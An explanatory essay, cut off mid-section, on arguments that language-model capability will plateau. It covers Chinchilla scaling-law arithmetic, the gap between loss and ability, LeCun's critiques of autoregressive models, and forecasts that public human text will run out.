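# Arguments that AI capability will plateau: limits of data, verification and reliability, and the case for new architectures

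## How language models are trained, and what a plateau would mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. More recently, developers have also trained them by trial and error. Some researchers expect this way of building AI to stop yielding large gains, an outcome usually called a plateau. They give different reasons and don't all mean the same thing by "plateau". Telling their claims apart takes some knowledge of how developers make these models.

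### From text to agent

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a token averages about 0.8 of an English word). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text well but is not yet very good at following instructions.

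Training a language model lowers a number called the loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write it as the average of −log p(x_t | x_<t) over all positions t in the text, where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to x_t. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

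Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. In early versions, human raters supplied the scores. Much of the plateau debate concerns a later version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check accepts or rejects the result. For example, a test suite runs the model's code, or a program compares its answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Models trained this way often write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so they use more inference compute, the computation used to produce a response.

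Developers also use the models as agents. An agent works in a loop in which the model issues a command, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input, until the task is finished. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. An agent with a perfect plan can still make a mistake carrying out step 300.

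### The Chinchilla scaling law

Large pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers want to know roughly what they will get before they pay for one. They train many small models, fit a formula to the losses and extrapolate. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

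L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and even an ideal predictor would have this much loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model being too small.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on too little text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two extra terms shrink.

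*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes every token is new to the model. Repeated text needs a different formula.

The computation for a training run, C, is about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for six model sizes, and the two agreed to within 10%.

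With a fixed amount of computation, developers must therefore choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had favoured size, recommending that ten times the computation go towards a model 5.5 times bigger and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same computation as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. Developers often use far more tokens per parameter, because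 a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run.

The published constants for Chinchilla are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, so the term for model size is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or about 0.083. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the term for text is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding these to the floor, E, gives a loss of 1.94. Training the same model on ten times as much text would multiply D^β by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, so the text term would fall to a little over half its original value.

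| Training tokens | Loss due to limited text | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.859 | 15.6% |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.818 | 16.2% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.078. The second lowers it by 0.041 and takes ten times as much text and computation as the first. Growing the model along with the text helps, but the returns still diminish. With these constants, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the computation.

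So the formula has predicted diminishing returns since 2022. If the latest tenfold increase reduced the loss by less than the one before, that confirms the formula and isn't yet a plateau. Pretraining would plateau only if losses came out above the curve or developers could no longer find or afford the next tenfold increase. The formula also doesn't include time, so how fast models improve each year depends on how fast the inputs grow, which depends partly on money. If computation grows by the same factor every year, and text and model size keep pace, the loss above the floor falls by the same percentage every year.

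The constants in the formula are too uncertain to read a ceiling from E. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got 1.82 instead of 1.69 for E, the floor, and 0.37 instead of 0.28 for β. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, using ten times as much text more than halves the text term, but that term starts out smaller, so the gain in the example drops from 0.078 to about 0.043.

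Better fitting doesn't remove the problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs, searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method returns, and extended them to 300 times the largest run. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread comes from the standard method missing the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

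The formula's shape is also open to question. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula errs by several percent when model size and the amount of text are badly out of proportion, and that a version in which the two interact cuts the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A fitted curve is useful for planning the next training run, but it is weak evidence that improvement will end soon or that it will continue.

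### Why loss is not ability

The loss is only a loose measure of what people care about, which is what a model can do. Based on each model's size and amount of training text, the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of under 3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues measured scores of 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored more than ten points higher than Gopher on average but did worse on four of the 62 tasks.

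This unevenness is common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped late, fluctuated erratically or showed no trend. Measuring the loss on a different sample of text could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

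However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even when their size and architecture differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding. Loss carries a lot of information about ability, but the relationship between the two differs from task to task, and often nobody knows it in advance.

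A model's scores on short tests can flatten while the length of task it can finish grows quickly. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task. It then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. Sinha and colleagues rearrange this to get the length of task that the model completes with probability s, which is H = ln s / ln p. For a success rate of one half, 99% accuracy per step gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. The feasible task becomes ten times longer, but a test of single steps shows a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation. The assumptions are crude, since accuracy per step fell as the task went on in Sinha and colleagues' own experiments and real agents sometimes catch their mistakes, but the general point still holds.

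The Chinchilla law also covers only pretraining. L doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning or from reasoning longer when it answers.

### Three claims under one word

**Progress per year will slow.** This claim is only about speed, so AI could still reach any level eventually. It would be supported if broad measures of capability rose more slowly than their earlier trend for several years. One disappointing release would not be enough. Benchmarks on which models already score near 100% can't provide evidence either way, because scores have little room to rise. A slowdown may also have causes outside the technology, such as investors losing patience. If the broad measures match or exceed their earlier trend, the claim is wrong for that period.

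Governments plan around claims of this kind. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four separate scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes trajectories in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and describes the slow one as a world where AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. This description ties the speed of progress to the level AI reaches, although fast progress can stop early and slow progress can eventually reach a high level.

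**One method reaches a limit, but others may still produce gains.** For instance, pretraining on human text might stop improving models while reinforcement learning continues to improve them. Good evidence of such a limit comes from controlled experiments in which researchers scale up one ingredient, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the gains disappear. Overall progress is a poor guide because developers who hit a limit with one method move their money to another. Pretraining could be finished while models keep getting better, and much of the disagreement in this debate comes from treating either claim as a refutation of the other.

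**The whole family of language models has a ceiling below human level.** This is the strongest claim and the hardest to test. Supporting it would take tasks that people can do but on which successive generations of language models make no progress, preferably with a theoretical reason for the failure. The evidence would be stronger still if a different architecture succeeded at those tasks with similar resources. A slow year or the exhaustion of one training method would not be enough. The claim weakens whenever language models do something its proponents predicted they could not do. Both sides need to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, because a system that combines one with search, a proof checker and a camera could be classified either way. Otherwise, proponents could protect the claim by excluding any system that succeeds.

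Most of the debate concerns four arguments. The argument from data is that larger models need more text than people have written. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens. The argument from verification is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which exists for code and mathematics but not for most work. The argument from reliability assumes that the p^H formula from the previous pages holds, and concludes that agents will keep failing at long tasks. These three arguments mostly support a ceiling on one method, or a slowdown. The argument from architecture is directed at language models as a whole, and its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years.

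## LeCun's case against language models, 2022 to 2026

LeCun made his name with convolutional neural networks, which are used in much of modern computer vision. In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, he published a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". In its abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do, and how they could reason and plan. He proposed building AI around a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions. In a ZDNET interview that year, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he compared the paper to saying that we need to build rockets and giving the basic principles but not the details.

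LeCun made most of his case against language models later, in lectures and posts. He argues that their errors accumulate as they generate text, that text contains too little information about the world, and that they cannot plan because they use a fixed amount of computation per token.

### What LeCun denies and what he grants

LeCun denies that language models are a route to human-level intelligence. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, he wrote that autoregressive models, which produce one token at a time, cannot approach it (LeCun, 2024). He later warned in a New York Times interview that the industry was heading toward a "dead end" (summarised in NYU, 2026). In April 2026 he said that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human level, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture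 at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. His Harvard slides recommended them for drafting, polishing prose and helping programmers. By March 2026 he was telling Wired that they were becoming "really good at generating code" and would probably become useful in many more applications (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July that they handle sequences of symbols well. The Harvard slides also state that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains.

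LeCun claims that the whole family of language models has a ceiling, and better coding models don't contradict that. But in the same slides he made narrower claims that are easier to test. He listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things language models are not good for. The claim about tools was soon out of date. At Brown two years later, LeCun himself complained that everyone in AI was talking about agents, which work by using tools.

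### Errors that add up

LeCun posted his best-known argument on Twitter in 2023, and the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") has a copy. The argument treats all possible answers to a question as a branching tree, where each new token determines the next branch and only some branches lead to correct answers. If e is the probability that any one token leaves the correct branches, and the model can't get back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the p^H formula from the previous section, with tokens in place of steps and 1 − e in place of p.

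| Error rate per token, e | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. In his 2024 slides, he called the flaw "not fixable (without a major redesign)". When he showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

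Independence is only one of the conditions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two more: e has to be the same at every position, and the model must never be able to repair an error. If error rates can vary and one error can affect the chance of another, but the model still can't repair any of them, the probability of a correct answer is a product:

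P(correct) = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n)

Here e_t is the probability that token t leaves the correct branches, given that every earlier token stayed on them. The product shrinks exponentially if e_t stays at or above some fixed positive level. If e_t falls fast enough as the text grows, the product levels off above zero. With e_t = 0.1/t², for example, the product never drops below about 84%. Judging the argument therefore requires measurements of how error rates change in real models.

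A model's ability to correct its mistakes matters most. It can write down a wrong intermediate result, notice and fix it, and still reach the right answer. Miranda suggests describing this with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at each token. If the chance of leaving the track is 0.001 per token and the chance of returning is 0.01, a model deep into a long answer is on track about 91% of the time, and this figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer. An automatic checker such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, makes returning easier because the system can discard a bad step and try again. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits real success rates, but the post reports no measurements.

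Some evidence that models could recover from errors already existed in 2023. A commenter on the post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that models give better final answers when they first write out their reasoning. If the risk of error could only grow with length, the extra tokens should have made the answers worse. Another commenter agreed but thought this did not refute a stronger claim about what happens as outputs grow ever longer. The two positions are compatible, since an answer could improve over its first thousand tokens and still deteriorate over the next million.

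Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token matters equally. They separate key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from tokens that grammar and the neighbouring words largely determine. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If k of the n tokens are key, their formula is:

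P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They expect e_non, the error rate of the other tokens, to approach zero as context builds up.

However, separating the tokens doesn't by itself prevent exponential decay. Take an answer of 10,000 tokens with an average error rate of 0.001, and suppose all the errors fall on the key 9%. Each of the 900 key tokens then has an error rate of about 0.011, and the answer is correct about 0.004% of the time, about the same as before. The improvement comes from a further assumption, that key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. If k grew like the square root of n, there would be only 100 key tokens, and the answer would be correct about 33% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. This may be true of an essay, but a computer program twice as long usually has more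 places to go wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used. Voting raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 points. They treat this as evidence against (1 − e)^n, but voting would help even if that formula were exactly right. If 37% of attempts are correct and the wrong ones are spread over dozens of different answers, the correct answer still gets the most votes. The result does show that a system can be far more reliable than a single run of its model. Voting works only when the mistakes differ from run to run, so it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact.

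On some tasks, LeCun's formula is too optimistic. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examined repetitive tasks with a single correct output and found that accuracy drops off a cliff, typically at lengths of between about 10 and 300. That is far less text than the models can take in, so they hadn't run out of room. Independent errors would produce a gentler decline. The paper's explanation is that errors at different positions reinforce each other, and it represents this with an equation like those physicists use for magnets:

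E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j − h Σ s_i

Each s_i indicates whether position i is correct, h is a general tendency towards being correct, and J_ij is the strength of the link between positions i and j. If every J_ij is zero, the equation reduces to the exponential formula. The models' design inspired this equation but does not imply it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also studied long mechanical tasks, including arithmetic. They attribute the mistakes to small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. These inaccuracies accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, with some exceptions. LeCun's slide cites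 Dziri and colleagues (2023), who argued that language models struggle to combine simple operations into complex ones. Raju and Netrapalli offer noise as an alternative explanation for these failures, and they reduced it by changing the prompt.

So errors do accumulate when a model works straight through a mechanical task, sometimes faster than LeCun's formula predicts. The formula fits much less well when the model can check and revise its work. A single success can't refute the formula, because any success is consistent with a small enough e. For instance, an e of about five in a million would leave a model right 90% of the time after 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Better evidence against the formula would be a success rate that stops falling as one model's answers get longer.

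### Hallucination as a built-in flaw

LeCun also states in his slides that language models "cannot be made factual". If so, their plausible false statements, usually called hallucinations, would result from their design. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, but their central result is a proof that anyone can check.

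They consider a base model whose training text contains no errors at all, and show that it will still produce some. Birthdays are the simplest case. They follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many never appear. If 20% appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The general result is:

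err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's outputs that are false or otherwise invalid.
- err_iiv is the error rate of a test that uses the model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from invalid ones.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of invalid ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday.
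- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies.

A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones must either produce false ones or be badly calibrated. Pretraining pushes the calibration error, δ, towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

But the proof doesn't assume that a model predicts one token at a time. It covers any model that learns the distribution of language, so it would also apply to the fluent, non-autoregressive model LeCun asks for. It also shows that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

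Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still hallucinate because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated level of confidence. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure. This would encourage models to say when they don't know, but it wouldn't give them the missing knowledge, and a model that often declines to answer may not be much use.

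Some mathematical results about hallucination define it in a way that has little to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework of Kalai and Vempala (2024), an earlier version of this work, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

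### Text against a child's eyesight

LeCun argues that text contains too little of what people know. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that nothing we learn in our first few years of life has anything to do with language (excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). He supports his argument by comparing the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data that reaches a child's brain.

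His estimates have changed a lot. In March 2024 he assumed 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. For the child, he assumed 16,000 waking hours in the first four years and two million optic nerve fibres carrying ten bytes per second each. In September 2025 he used a larger body of text and a much smaller figure for the child.

| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
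|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 0.9 × 10^14 bytes |
| Vision in the first four years | 1.1 × 10^15 bytes | 1.1 × 10^14 bytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 50 | about 1.2 |

In the later figures, thirty trillion tokens at three bytes each make 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. The eyes deliver two megabytes per second, or one byte per fibre per second, which is a tenth of the earlier rate. Over sixteen thousand hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds, that makes about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported an interview (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*) in which LeCun gave essentially the same calculation and concluded from it that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

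By his newer figures, though, a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models, so text is no longer scarce compared with vision. The conclusion now has to depend on what the data contain, which byte counts don't measure.

Bytes are a poor measure of information. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about seven gigabytes and learns almost nothing. Text is repetitive too. The Chinchilla loss of 1.94 from the previous section corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, compared with the 24 bits in a three-byte token, so a good model could compress text to roughly an eighth of its size. Video usually compresses much further because consecutive frames are so similar. Some repetition is useful, since a system that learns by prediction needs data in which one part helps to predict another. But once the repetition is removed, we can't tell from LeCun's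 sum whether the child or the language model has received more information.

People born blind are also a problem for the comparison, because they receive none of this visual data yet learn to speak, reason and plan. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't require 10^14 bytes from the optic nerve. Text alone may still not be enough, since blind children also hear, touch things and move around. Many current models also train on images and sound, so an argument about text alone doesn't apply to them directly. LeCun replies that models that generate images in full waste computation on unpredictable detail, which his own design, JEPA, is meant to avoid.

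LeCun gave his clearest test of what text lacks in January 2022, in an earlier conversation with Fridman. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said this is too obvious for anyone to write down, so a language model would never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer such questions. In the 2024 interview, LeCun responded to successes of this kind by saying that developers train their models on the questions people commonly ask, but that this covers only a tiny fraction of the questions people could ask.

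That reply could explain why a model answers one famous question, and it could be tested with many variants of the question that have never appeared online. But even if the reply is right, the original prediction was wrong, because LeCun predicted that no language model would learn the fact from text at all. Either text contains more everyday physics than he thought, or models can infer some of it from what people do write down.

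### Fixed computation and planning

A language model performs the same number of operations for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion, whether the token is "the" or the "yes" that answers a difficult maths problem. LeCun concluded in 2024 that such models have "weak representational power" and don't really reason or plan.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made this argument much weaker. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes, so it can use one result to work out another. It still uses a fixed amount of computation per token, but it can use more computation on an answer by writing more tokens first. Writing 10,000 tokens before the answer takes thousands of times as much computation as answering straight away.

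Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered either 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one. If every token carried the same risk of a fatal error, R1's longer answer would have been less reliable.

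LeCun, however, defines planning as imagining possible actions, predicting the result of each with a world model, and choosing the sequence that comes closest to a goal, not just working through intermediate steps. He thinks a planner should also do this at several levels of detail. In his example, someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris first decides to go to the airport, then to take a taxi, and then to walk down to the street. At Brown he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he considers acting without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous.

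Whether language models predict the results of actions is partly a matter of definition. A coding agent can predict in writing that deleting a file will make a test fail, and then run the test to check. Text describes the state of a program almost completely, so predicting in words works fairly well there. It is much harder to describe in words how a wet plate will slip in someone's hand. LeCun's argument is therefore weakest for software, where he grants that the models are good, and strongest for the physical world, where, he told the Brown audience, they are "completely helpless".

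In November 2026, LeCun defended his case by pointing to what AI still couldn't do in the physical world. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, by working with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there are still no level-5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training. He didn't dispute the mathematics, although he had listed maths among the weaknesses of language models in 2024.

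One user answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and LeCun himself counts 16,000 hours of it before age four. Another noted that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, but a service that works only in certain places isn't level 5. LeCun's examples are fair evidence against the claim that AI now surpasses people at everything. They are weaker evidence of a ceiling on language models, because no other approach, including his own, has produced a level-5 car or a robot with the abilities of an 8-year-old.

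## Forecasts that human text will run out, 2022 to 2026

The argument from data concerns how much text exists, regardless of its content. The best-known estimate of when developers will run out comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their heavily revised 2024 version gives a later date.

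### How much text there is

The 2024 version estimates the number of tokens on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, by multiplying the number of web pages by the bytes of text per page and the tokens per byte.

To estimate the number of pages, Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words, measured how common each was in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, for example, Google's index must hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was in fact 250 billion, but the 95% interval ran from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

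250 × 10^9 pages × 7,000 bytes per page × 1/4 token per byte ≈ 4.4 × 10^14 tokens

This is about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion, because Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that drew each quantity from a range of plausible values, and the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. The 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other researchers' experiments with training models on filtered web text that between 10% and 40% of it is usable after duplicates are removed. They also assumed that training on the same text repeatedly is worth having three to five times as much text, since a model can learn something from a second or third pass. The two adjustments almost cancel out. With 20% usable and a fourfold gain from repetition, 510 trillion tokens become about 410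 trillion. In a summary with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put this effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The effective stock counts text once for each time a model trains on it, so the number of unique usable tokens is smaller, about 100 trillion if 20% of the indexed web is good enough to train on.

Even this may be generous, judging by the training data for Beam, a recent open model from the company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. At 7,000 bytes per page, these would hold about 170 trillion tokens. The final dataset had only 13.7 trillion different tokens, including code and documents from other sources, so Reflection kept less than a tenth of its web text. The rest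 isn't necessarily useless, since some of it was near-duplicates and a company with limited computation can be selective. Better tools can also recover usable text. Reflection found that a standard set of filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text it kept, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

### When models would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand for training data in two ways and gave them equal weight. For the first, they fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest dataset would grow fortyfold, to 400 trillion tokens, in a little over four years.

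The second method starts from a forecast of how much computation developers will be able to afford. Training takes C = 6 × N × D operations, and the Chinchilla rule recommends 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

D = √(20C/6)

For C = 5 × 10^28 operations, D is about 410 trillion tokens, and the model would have about 20 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach this level in 2028, their median date for using all public human text, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

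Developers often exceed the Chinchilla ratio. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the same computation requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. This is almost one year's growth, so the text runs out about a year earlier. The 2024 summary also covers a hundredfold increase in the ratio, which would have used up the stock by 2025.

The forecast date depends less on the size of the stock of text than on how fast demand grows. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months. The top of the 95% interval for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but this shifts the date by only about three years. Starting from Meta's Llama 3, which used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets would reach 400 trillion in early 2028 at the historical growth rate, but not until about 2032 if they grew by half each year.

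The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Penedo and colleagues (2023) then showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together these changes made the estimate 10 to 25 times larger, enough for roughly three or four more years of growth.

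The first forecast failed because its definition of good text was too narrow. Llama 3's dataset alone was larger than the forecast's estimate of the world's supply. The 2028 date depends on similar judgements about quality, and Beam's data suggest that the next correction could make it earlier or later.

### What developers have disclosed

If training datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, they would reach 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and about 86 trillion in 2026. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, usually disclose how many tokens they used. Their technical reports include *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

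| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 36 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 86 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 | 86 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 | 86 |

Two models kept up with the trend in 2025, but none of the 2026 models comes close. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used 38% of the tokens the trend implies, fewer than either of the 2025 leaders. Growth within individual companies was also slower than the trend. Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens and GLM-5, seven months later, on 28.5 trillion, while the trend implies about 38 trillion.

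Token counts are only roughly comparable. Companies split text into tokens differently, and Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes its developers tested. The counts also include repeated text. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens included only 13.7 trillion unique ones, so it was trained on each about 1.7 times on average. Some of the text is also synthetic. For Trinity Large, an open model with a dataset of 17 trillion tokens, the developers generated over 8 trillion tokens. Counting only new human text would put these models even further below the trend.

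### Scarce text or a change of priorities

One explanation is that good text is already scarce. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a December 2024 speech that the field had reached "peak data". The Kimi K2 technical report cites the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" and concludes that models must learn more from each token.

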